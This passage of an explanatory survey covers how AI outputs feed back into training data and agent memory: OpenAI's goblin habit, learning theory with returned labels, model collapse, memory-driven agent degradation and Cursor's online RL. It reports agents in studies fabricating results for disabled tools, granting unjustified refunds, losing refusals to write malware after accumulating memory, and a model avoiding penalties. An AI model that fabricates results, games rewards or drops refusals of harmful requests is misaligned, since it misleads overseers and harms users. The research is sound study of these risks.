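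After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit, which changed the model's context but not its weights. Removing the source of a habit prevents new examples of it but doesn't remove existing ones from datasets.

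OpenAI found the goblins because people noticed a strange word and could then search for it. The problem had not shown up as a drop in test scores or a spike in training measurements. A habit such as slight overconfidence could spread the same way, but there would be no keyword to search for.

### When a label may be the learner's own

Often nobody knows which training examples came from a model. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an audit, based on detection software, which estimated that the AI-written share of posts on Medium and Quora rose from about 2% in early 2022 to 37–39% by October 2024. They also cite a 2023 study of crowd workers hired to write summaries, in which 33% to 46% pasted in a language model's output. Even data that developers pay people to write may therefore contain model outputs.

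Their theory, introduced earlier, concerns how many mistakes a learner must make when some of its training labels are its own earlier outputs. Suppose a website gives every post a severity score from 1 to 1,000. Moderators remove every post at or above a cut-off score, which a filter has to learn. The cut-off may be so high that every post stays up. The training log mixes the moderators' decisions with those of earlier versions of the filter, without recording who made which.

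In each round, the learner chooses a rule. The environment then shows it a post with a label, which is either correct or the one that an earlier rule of the learner's gave that post. The round counts as a mistake only if the label is correct and the current rule disagrees with it. The learner never finds out which labels were correct.

This problem is easy when the model's outputs don't come back as training data. There are 1,001 possible rules, and the halving algorithm takes a majority vote among those that fit all the labels so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. It can therefore make at most 9 mistakes. With N possible scores, this maximum grows only as log N.

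Returned outputs can make this algorithm fail after a single correct label. Its first rule removes posts scoring 501 or more. If the first label shows that a post scoring 600 should stay up, the majority vote then removes posts scoring 801 or more. That first label must be correct, because the learner has no earlier rule whose output could return.

The first rule removed a post with a score of 700, the second keeps it, and the evidence so far allows either. Both "remove" and "keep" could now be returned outputs for this post, so the learner can learn nothing from either label. The environment can show the post in every round with whichever label the learner's current rule does not give it. The correct label may be the one it shows more often, and then the learner is wrong in at least half of those rounds, however many there are. Dmitriev and colleagues call the set of such posts a trap region,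 and prove that a learner must avoid creating one to keep its mistakes from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The conservative learner

A more cautious algorithm avoids the trap. It starts with a rule that removes nothing, and changes its cut-off only when a post it would have kept is labelled "remove". It then lowers the cut-off to that post's score.

This works because the cut-off only moves down. Every earlier rule kept all the posts below the current cut-off, so a "remove" label on one of them cannot be a returned output and must be correct. A "keep" label above the cut-off might be a returned output, but the learner doesn't need it, because a correct "remove" label has already shown that all posts at or above the cut-off should be removed.

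The learner's only mistakes are keeping posts it should remove. After each mistake, it lowers the cut-off by at least one point, so it makes at most 1,000 mistakes. A builder who would rather remove too much than too little can instead use a learner that starts by removing everything and only ever raises the cut-off.

A thousand mistakes is far more than 9, but no learner can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the environment gives correct "remove" labels to posts with scores of 1,000, 999, 998 and so on. The conservative learner makes a mistake every time. If it jumped from 1,000 to 500 to avoid some of these mistakes, it would have given both labels to the posts in between without evidence for either, creating a trap region. Starting from a cut-off in the middle would at best halve the number of mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the environment can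 force any learner to make on the order of N mistakes.

In this worst case, the posts arrive in an adversarial order. The conservative learner does much better if they arrive at random from a fixed distribution and every label is correct. It then makes a mistake in round t only if the new post should be removed and scores lower than every earlier post that should be removed, which has probability at most 1/t. Over a million rounds, it averages at most about 14 mistakes. Returned "keep" labels can raise this number, because the learner ignores them and its cut-off stays too high for longer.

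The same caution works for other kinds of rule, but it may require predictions that no single rule in the original set would make. Suppose researchers know that a drug works in at most two ranges of doses, and correct labels show that it works at 10, 20 and 30 milligrams. Two ranges must cover all three doses, so any such rule includes everything between 10 and 20 or everything between 20 and 30. If the learner's earlier rules predicted no effect at the doses in between, either guess creates a trap region. A learner that can predict an effect at only the three confirmed doses avoids this. For sets of rules like this one, Dmitriev and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to the original rules can keep making mistakes indefinitely, while the cautious learner makes a limited number if the number of possible doses is finite.

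If the log did record where each label came from, the learner could discard the returned outputs and use halving on the rest, making 9 mistakes instead of as many as 1,000. Real systems fall between these cases. Many choose their outputs partly at random, so an adversary could not fully control which label returns, and datasets often include a small share of labels that people have audited. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest both as extensions of their theory but do not work out how much they would help. Returned errors also affect agents that keep notes, as the next section discusses.

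### Generating new text from returned text

Even without labels, a language model's training text may contain the model's own earlier output. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study this with a framework that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed in 2024. In this framework, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, such as all the programs that run without errors. The environment secretly picks one language from a known collection. In each round, it shows the generator an example and the generator responds with a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it writes is valid and new.

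In the version with returned outputs, an example can also be any string the generator wrote earlier, even an invalid one. Whether the generator can still succeed depends on how strong a guarantee one asks for:

| Guarantee | When the generator must succeed | With returned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | After a number of different examples that is the same for every language in the collection | Survives, with the same number of examples |
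| Non-uniform | After a number of different examples that may depend on the language | Survives for finite collections, fails for some infinite ones |
| In the limit | At some point, provided the environment eventually shows every valid string | Survives if one can number the languages 1, 2, 3 and so on; fails for some larger collections |
| Proper, in the limit | At some point, by naming a language from the collection that contains no invalid strings | Fails even for one collection of four languages |

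The uniform guarantee still holds because the number of examples the generator needs is known in advance. Until it has received that many, it repeats the first example, which must be valid because the generator had not yet produced any output that could come back. Any output that comes back during this period is therefore valid. Afterwards, the generator has enough information to produce only valid strings.

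The non-uniform guarantee can fail because the generator has no way to determine how long to wait. In the example from Racca and colleagues, one language contains all the positive whole numbers. Each of the others contains all the negative whole numbers, zero, and the positive whole numbers up to some limit n. Suppose the generator needs five examples to succeed if the language is the positive numbers. The environment shows it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then returns whatever the generator writes. The generator has to keep writing new positive numbers, such as 6, 7 and 8.

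But the same examples could have come from the language with the limit 5, if every number after the fifth were an invalid output returned as data. Once enough different numbers have appeared, the guarantee for that language also applies, and the generator should write only new strings from it. It cannot satisfy both guarantees, because the only numbers in both languages are 1 to 5, which it has already seen.

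For the weaker guarantee in the limit, Racca and colleagues give an algorithm called Witness Protection, which uses as evidence only examples that it has not written itself. For each pair of languages still under consideration, it also chooses a "witness", a string that belongs to one language but not the other, and avoids writing it. If a witness then appears among the examples, it cannot be a returned output, so the algorithm can rule out any language that does not contain it.

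Naming a whole language is riskier than writing one string at a time, because any string in the named language can then come back as training data. The four languages in the table show why. Two contain all the numbers from zero up, plus either −1 or −2. The other two contain all the numbers from zero down, plus either 1 or 2. Suppose the environment shows 0 and the generator names the language that runs from zero down and includes 1. The environment can now show −1 and −2, followed by all the positive numbers. This fits both of the languages that run upwards, since either −1 or −2 could be a returned output. The generator cannot tell which of the two languages is right, and each contains a number that is invalid in the other.

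### Data cleaning and watermarks

Racca and colleagues compare the way their algorithm discards possible returned outputs to data cleaning and watermarking. A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's text that lets software recognise it later. They also compare output filtering, in which a developer prevents a model from releasing certain text, to the decision not to write witnesses.

The theory also shows that a complete record of a model's outputs may not be enough to identify which data came from it. In the example with the positive numbers, the generator fails even though it can check every number against everything it has written, because a match shows only that the number could have come from the generator. In principle a watermark could provide more information, because the same sentence written independently by a person would not carry the mark. Filtering by content has a similar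 weakness, since a filter that removes every mention of goblins also removes fairy tales that mention them.

Real data are messier than the theory assumes. People paraphrase and edit generated text, mix it with their own writing, and use models from several companies, so a developer cannot count on finding exact copies. Racca and colleagues also point out that withholding strings may conflict with the goal of producing varied output. But the failures they describe arise only when the worst examples are deliberately selected, which is not usually true of web data.

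### Model collapse

If each new model learns mainly from the output of earlier ones, quality can decline over the generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models lose rare content first, and later their output covers a narrow range that barely resembles the original data.

Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences for the next model to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one will use it.

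Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on text the previous one produced. Performance declined when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it in every generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that most earlier work had unrealistically assumed that each generation's output replaces the previous data, whereas new text on the web usually joins the old. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories and compared the two cases. The error on test stories rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, because the error also rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with a set of generated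 stories as large as the accumulated dataset.

An analysis of a simple linear model shows why the original data matter. If each generation's data replace the last, each generation adds about the same amount of squared error (one unit), so 100 generations add about 100 units. If data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, and its random errors add about 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. Replacing the data with ever larger generated sets adds about 1/i units each time, which comes to about 5 units after 100 generations and continues to grow.

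Accumulation did not prevent all the damage in their experiments. A model that generated pictures of faces still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even with accumulation, avoiding collapse depends on further mathematical conditions.

### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. According to *Position* (2025), researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a series of models avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, require the error to shrink to zero as data accumulate. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with that of a model trained on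 the same amount of natural data.

Turgeman and Tirer study a simple case in which each generation estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve in one or more dimensions. Every new batch mixes real and generated data, and the learner does not know which is which. If no real data arrive after the first batch, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value but does not shrink to zero. This series therefore avoids collapse under the first definition above but not under the second.

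They prove that the error shrinks to zero exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the expected share of real data in the new batch, $n_t$ is the size of that batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the total amount of data after adding it. With batches of equal size, the fraction is about 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even this small share is enough. The real share can also fall towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. A share that falls as 1/log t is enough, but one that falls as 1/√t is not.

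However, the model may approach the truth too slowly to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error falls as 1/t, as fast as with only real data. If the generated share α is more than half, Turgeman and Tirer's set-up implies that the error falls only as $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. When 90% of the data are generated, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10 times as many when less than half are generated. They therefore still see value in detecting generated data. They also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures, and the results were broadly in line with the theory. However, the theory concerns a bell curve, which is far simpler than language.

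These results assume that generated data enter the pool without selection. Developers usually choose which outputs to train on, and this can help if they keep only correct answers. A later section discusses models that are rewarded for writing useful training data. But selection can also favour a habit that nobody wanted, as the Nerdy reward did. Suppose answers that mention goblins are 10% more likely to be kept than others, and each generation's output replaces the last. If goblins start in one answer in 1,000, they reach one in 100 after about 24 generations. If each generation's outputs are instead added to all the earlier data in equal batches, goblins are only about 50% more common after 100 generations than at the start, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

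## Retrieval and memory: changing behaviour without changing weights

When an agent keeps notes and records between tasks, an error in them can recur in later tasks even though the agent's weights stay fixed. This is similar to how a model's wrong answer can end up in its training data.

### The memory update

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle that fits most of these agents. Let $x_k$ be the k-th task, $M_k$ the rollouts the agent has recorded so far, and $S_k$ the rules and summaries it has drawn from them. Then

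$$C_k = R(x_k,\ M_k \cup S_k), \qquad \tau_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_k, C_k)$$

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{(x_k, \tau_k, y_k)\}, \qquad S_{k+1} = U(S_k, A_k;\ M_{k+1})$$

A retrieval procedure R selects context $C_k$ from the memory. The policy, whose weights θ never change, then produces a rollout $\tau_k$ with outcome $y_k$, and the agent adds both to its records. The agent may also infer new rules $A_k$ from the records, and a maintenance procedure U determines which rules to keep.

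The agent's behaviour affects this cycle in four places:

- **Attempting.** The records cover only what the agent tried. If it never opens a testing tool, it has no record of the tool working.
- **Writing.** The agent, or the program around it, may keep some rollouts and drop others. Its notes on why an attempt succeeded can also be wrong.
- **Summarising.** The same model usually writes the rules, so it decides which details of a rollout matter.
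- **Retrieving.** Most systems look for stored tasks that resemble the new one. The search method may be fixed, but what it can find depends on everything the agent has written. In some systems the model also writes the search queries.

An agent that searches a read-only collection influences only the last of these, and only within a task.

### Copying earlier attempts

Retrieved records matter because agents tend to imitate them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They studied three agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through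 at least 1,200 tasks, under four policies for adding records:

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For two of the agents, storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new. Checking attempts against the correct answer worked best, but this was a substitute for a careful human reviewer, which deployed agents often lack. Using a language model to check them was less reliable. It nearly doubled the hospital agent's success rate, but the driving agent did worse than if it had stored nothing new.

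A simple model shows how storing every attempt can degrade an agent's memory and performance. The agent retrieves one record at random, then succeeds 80% of the time if the record is correct and 20% of the time if it is wrong. It starts with 100 correct records, so at first a fifth of its new records are wrong. Retrieving those lowers its success rate, so a larger share of later records is wrong. By the time the memory holds 2,400 records, only about 64% are correct, and that share keeps falling toward 50%. If the agent stores only its correct attempts, it keeps succeeding 80% of the time. With a filter that admits 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, the share of correct records settles at about 89% and the success rate at about 74%.

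Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so similar outputs alone do not prove copying. But Xiong and colleagues found that agents with many errors in memory did poorly even when the retrieved task was a close match, as we would expect if they were copying. They also tested deleting records that agents rarely retrieved and records that had led to poor results. Combined with selective addition, this raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

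### Rollouts, rules and skills

ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, includes tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. An agent could store what it learns from such a task as a rollout, which lists each action and its result. It could instead store a rule, such as "go straight to the microwave and don't search the cupboards". Or it could write a skill, which is code or a fixed procedure that heats any object and puts it in a given place.

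| Form | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Shows the circumstances in which each action worked | Takes up a lot of context, and mixes useful steps with irrelevant or mistaken ones |
| Rule | Short and easy to apply | Leaves out the conditions that made it true |
| Skill | Does the same thing again without working it out afresh | Repeats any flaw exactly, including in situations its author did not foresee |

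The microwave rule is adapted from an illustration by Wang and colleagues, in which the game's opening description lists the microwave. The rule is bad advice in a kitchen where the microwave is hidden. An agent can notice the difference by rereading the original rollouts, but not from the rule alone.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested tools that agents write for themselves. They gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents based on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as a function that unpacks an archive. In the second, careless use of the tool was dangerous, for example because the archive was built to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of those cases the saved tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool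 without the necessary checks. Each pair targeted a known security weakness, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

In another of their examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data by deleting columns such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient.

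Good skills can help considerably. Wang and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. It solved 23% with no skills, 40% with correct skills that another model had written, and 20% with deliberately incorrect versions. That is about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones, so this test is better evidence that good skills help than that bad ones harm.

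### Ten rounds with a growing memory

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues compared forms of memory as agents accumulated experience. The agents used Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next or Gemma-4-31B-it. They worked in ALFWorld, in a simulated online shop called WebShop, and in ScienceWorld, which has elementary science tasks. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 training tasks, adding to its memory as it went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They repeated each run three times.

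One design stored only rollouts, one retrieved only rules, and one used both. In the fourth, called Anti-Persistence, the agent stored rollouts, wrote any guidance it needed for the current task, and discarded the guidance afterwards. The table gives success rates after the tenth round for five of the nine combinations of model and environment, and the average over all nine.

| Model and environment | No memory | Rules | Rollouts | Both | Temporary rules |
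|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 34.0% | 43.8% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average of all nine | 40.6% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

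The paper's title best fits the first row, where Llama did worse on ScienceWorld with both rollouts and rules than with no memory, and far worse than with rollouts alone. But this was the only one of the nine combinations in which using both scored below the agent without memory, and the gap was about four attempts out of 180. The gap between using both and using rollouts alone was 23 attempts, which is harder to attribute to chance.

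Bad rules may not fully explain the 7.2% score. The agent with both kinds of memory may often have stopped almost immediately, since it averaged 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 for the agent with only rollouts. But short runs alone do not explain the low score, because the agent with only rules averaged 1.33 calls and still succeeded 18.9% of the time.

Elsewhere, memory helped a great deal. Rollouts alone raised Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld by 23 percentage points and Qwen's on ScienceWorld by nearly 17. For Gemma on ScienceWorld, the combination that failed with Llama had the best average of any design. The results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Stored rules often add less than the rollouts they came from and can cancel some of the benefit.

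The fourth design does more than discard rules. Before each task, it chooses whether to read rollouts directly, extract useful action patterns from successes, plan a strategy from them, or write warnings from failures. It treats this choice as a bandit problem. For each option, it takes the average reward on up to ten similar past tasks and adds a bonus

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where N is the number of similar tasks it found and n is the number on which it used that option. With ten similar tasks, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one used four times gets 0.38. This keeps the agent returning to options that it has seldom tried, unlike the two-option learner that gave up on the better choice.

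To isolate the effect of discarding the rules, Wang and colleagues ran a version that wrote guidance the same way but saved it for later. Saving the guidance lowered the success rate in all four settings they tested. Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's fell by 3.3 percentage points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

### Why a deleted rule can come back

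An obvious response to a bad rule is to delete it. But by then the rule may have influenced the agent's rollouts, and the agent may draw the same wrong lesson from them again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The agent in an earlier section that tried a testing tool during a network failure, and noted that the tool does not work, shows how it could happen:

1. The agent reads the note before each of its next 20 tasks, so it checks its code by hand.
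2. It stores the 20 rollouts. Most of them succeed, and none of them uses the tool.
3. An engineer finds the note and deletes it.
4. The agent looks for patterns in its successful rollouts and writes a new rule: check code by hand.

The agent did not need the old note to write the new rule. If D is the set of rules the engineer deletes, the memory afterwards is

$$S^{+} = S \setminus D, \qquad M^{+} = M$$

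The rollouts in M are unchanged, and so is any rule the agent has already derived from them, unless the engineer also finds and deletes that rule. A wrong example in a fixed dataset does not generate new examples that agree with it.

Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening in one round of rule-writing into three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent writes and keeps a bad rule with a bad parent}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

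Here q is the chance that the agent draws on rollouts made with a bad rule in context, α is the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and η is the chance that the rule gets into memory. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 18%. Screening that cuts η to 0.3 reduces it to 6%, and excluding every affected rollout makes both q and the product zero. The formula does not imply that errors multiply from round to round.

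The evidence that error reproduction happens in practice is only correlational. The researchers flagged a rule as bad if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

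Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. If heating tasks are hard, a correct rule about heating will look bad because the agent retrieves it mostly on hard tasks. New rules derived from those tasks will also be about heating and look bad for the same reason. The paper also does not report how many rules were in each group, so the 55-point gap could come from only a few rules. A direct test would be to plant a wrong rule in one of two identical agents, remove it after some rounds, and compare the rules the two agents wrote afterwards.

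Better maintenance gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new skill before Qwen stored it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to the design with temporary rules reduced its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. That design does not fully avoid the problem either, because the temporary rules still shape the rollouts that the agent keeps.

### Safety drift

Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals, even when nothing in it concerns harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on 50 software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from them. They then asked the model to write malicious software. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. A benchmark measure of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The memory also served its intended purpose, raising the agent's success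 rate on 50 software problems from 46% to 60%, although these may have been the same problems it had learned from.

However, the prompt with the memory also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successful work and use those strategies, and the prompt without the memory did not. Adding the same encouragement to a memory of unrelated text would show how much of the drop in refusals came from the agent's experience. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose to 66.9%, so the prompt's wording clearly affects how often the agent refuses.

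In a second test, an agent's memory contained ratings of past actions. In a customer-service agent's records, for example, refunds pleased customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2% of the time. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro issued a refund. In one run of 40 such cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the judge rated Gemini's behaviour unsafe in 39 and GPT-5's in 14. None of the models behaved unsafely when the memory was empty. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the test shows how agents act on a misleading history but doesn't measure how often they build one.

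They also let a service agent accumulate its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth, then deteriorated suddenly. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. A single record can have this effect because the agent may retrieve it in many later conversations, whereas a single training example usually has little effect on a large model's weights. This result comes from one simulation, with ten test questions at each checkpoint.

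The evidence on fabricated results is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave agents tasks that required a tool, then disabled the tool. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, GPT-4.1 invented a result in 70.0% of cases, up from 60.0% without the memory. Qwen3-Coder-480B's rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. But there were only 30 cases, so each increase is three extra fabrications. The agents also used a ready-made collection of plans rather than a memory they had built during the test.

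Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested nine models on memories that mixed sound and misleading entries. Each case had three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answer in each round was added to its memory before the next. In half the runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. On questions about matters such as health and finance, the models gave unsafe answers 76% of the time in the first round. Without the biased user, the rate was 75% by the third round, so adding their own answers to a flawed memory did not by itself make the agents less safe on average. With the biased user, the rate rose to 86%.

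They tested three models without any memory. In the first round of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27% of the time, compared with 67% when it had the misleading memory. The other set of tests, in which agents used tools to carry out tasks, is less informative about memory because the two models compared there did about as badly without it as with it. Both also got worse over the three rounds either way, but the later tasks may have been harder.

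### Whether this counts as training

In the ordinary technical sense, an agent that only writes to its memory is not being trained, because no one changes its weights. But it does learn. After k tasks, the rule that determines its next action is

$$\pi_k(a \mid x) = \pi_\theta\big(a \mid x,\ R(x,\ M_k \cup S_k)\big)$$

The right-hand side depends on k even though θ does not. Two agents with identical weights but different memories therefore follow different policies, and a safety test of one may not apply to the other. For example, the coding model's 99.4% refusal rate would have been a poor predictor of how often the agent with its memory refused.

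The optimisation and sampling effects both have counterparts in memory. A new record changes what the agent does on later tasks, and the changed behaviour then produces different records.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to calculate a change to the weights, whereas in a memory agent, rewards matter only if they affect what the agent stores, retrieves or reads. An agent that stores every attempt without noting its outcome can pick up bad habits as easily as good ones. If it stores only successes and copies one at random, methods that succeed more often gradually take over, much as style Y overtook style X in the coding assistant example.

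A note usually affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it, while a weight update can affect any task. If the agent's earlier work has not changed the files or tools around it, emptying the memory restores the original policy exactly, though deleting a single note may not.

Some systems are on the boundary between memory and training. *TIMA* (2026) describes agents that encode experience in a separate module with its own parameters. The language model's weights stay fixed, but if gradient updates change the module as the agent works, part of the system is being trained.

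### From memory to weights

Memory becomes training when a developer uses the agent's records to change its weights. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) groups the methods into continual learning, which trains further on new information, model editing, and distillation. In distillation, a student model without the memory learns to give the answers that a teacher gives with it. A common way to write the aim is

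$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)\ \big\|\ \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where C is the retrieved context and θ′ are the student's weights. Say an agent uses the testing tool on 90% of tasks without its mistaken note and on 5% with it. A student that matches the teacher perfectly uses the tool 5% of the time with no note at all. Deleting the note then changes nothing.

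The method in *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) repeats this step. The model attempts problems with the help of retrieved experience, which lets it produce solutions it would rarely find unaided. It then rewrites these solutions as self-contained reasoning that doesn't mention the experience. Supervised training on a mixture of rewritten and original solutions produces a new model, which starts the next round. Training on both kinds keeps the model able to work with or without a memory.

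The rewriting is necessary because a model should not learn to cite notes it will not have. But it also hides that an idea came from a note, so someone who later inspects the training data would see a solution that appears to be the model's own reasoning.

Other methods start from rules or skills. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a written skill to generate demonstrations, then trains a small set of additional weights on them. At run time the system loads those weights instead of the skill's full text, which saves context. Because the base model stays frozen and each skill has its own weights, a developer can in principle remove a skill by not loading its weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes a method that deletes the retrieved passages from training examples, so the model has to learn to work without them.

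*Externalise the Memory* (2026) lists several recent systems that take this route. ASCENT trains on the agent's own verified rollouts while the agent is in use. UniMem puts recurring patterns into the weights and leaves rare ones in an external memory. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also trains its π*₀.₆ model on experience. OpenAI's goblins reached later models by a similar path, though without agent memory.

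A model can use experience trained into its weights without having to search for it, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* warns that such knowledge is hard to change or remove without side effects. An error that affected only tasks resembling the original one can affect other tasks once it is trained into the weights. The updated model also produces the next rollouts, so the memory loop and the training loop influence each other.

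### Shared memories and model-written documents

Agents can also influence one another through shared documents. A collection may be read-only for one agent while others write to it. A web search tool, for example, retrieves pages that people wrote with the help of language models. Similarly, a company's agents may write reports to an internal wiki and later search it for answers. An agent can then act on an error that another copy of the same model wrote, without any change to the model's weights.

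Sharing a memory between copies of an agent spreads useful discoveries quickly, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose 100 copies each independently have a 1% chance of writing a seriously wrong note on a given day. With separate memories, an average of one copy a day is affected. With a shared memory, there is a 63% chance that at least one such note appears that day, and every copy can retrieve it.

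Repetition then makes the error look better supported. Xie and colleagues constructed some memories in which several sources endorse the same bad advice, because an agent may mistake agreement for reliability. Shared documents can create this situation without an attacker. If ten agents read one mistaken note and each repeats it in a report, the next agent to search the wiki finds eleven entries that agree. To count them as one source, that agent would need a record of what each of the others had read before writing. For their audit of error reproduction, Wang and colleagues define such a record by attaching to each rollout the identifiers of the stored rules in the agent's context.

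## Training on live users who react to the system

Some companies retrain a deployed model on its users' reactions, sometimes within hours. The model's behaviour determines which responses people can react to, and over time it can also change the people, who learn what the model does well, adjust how much they rely on it, and give it different work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two such training loops in unusual detail, including two ways one of its models avoided penalties.

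### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit as they type, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In 2025, it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains it on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter, which scored each situation on 11 features and blocked the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself, using rewards like these:

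| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25%. A builder who wants a different threshold c can set the first two rewards to 1 − c and −c. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

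The policy gradient needs data from the current policy, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

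The feedback is partial. When Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0 whether or not the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. If programmers start to want a kind of suggestion that the model has almost stopped making, the data will contain little evidence of the change.

### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions. But a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer, so Cursor has also trained Composer on real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

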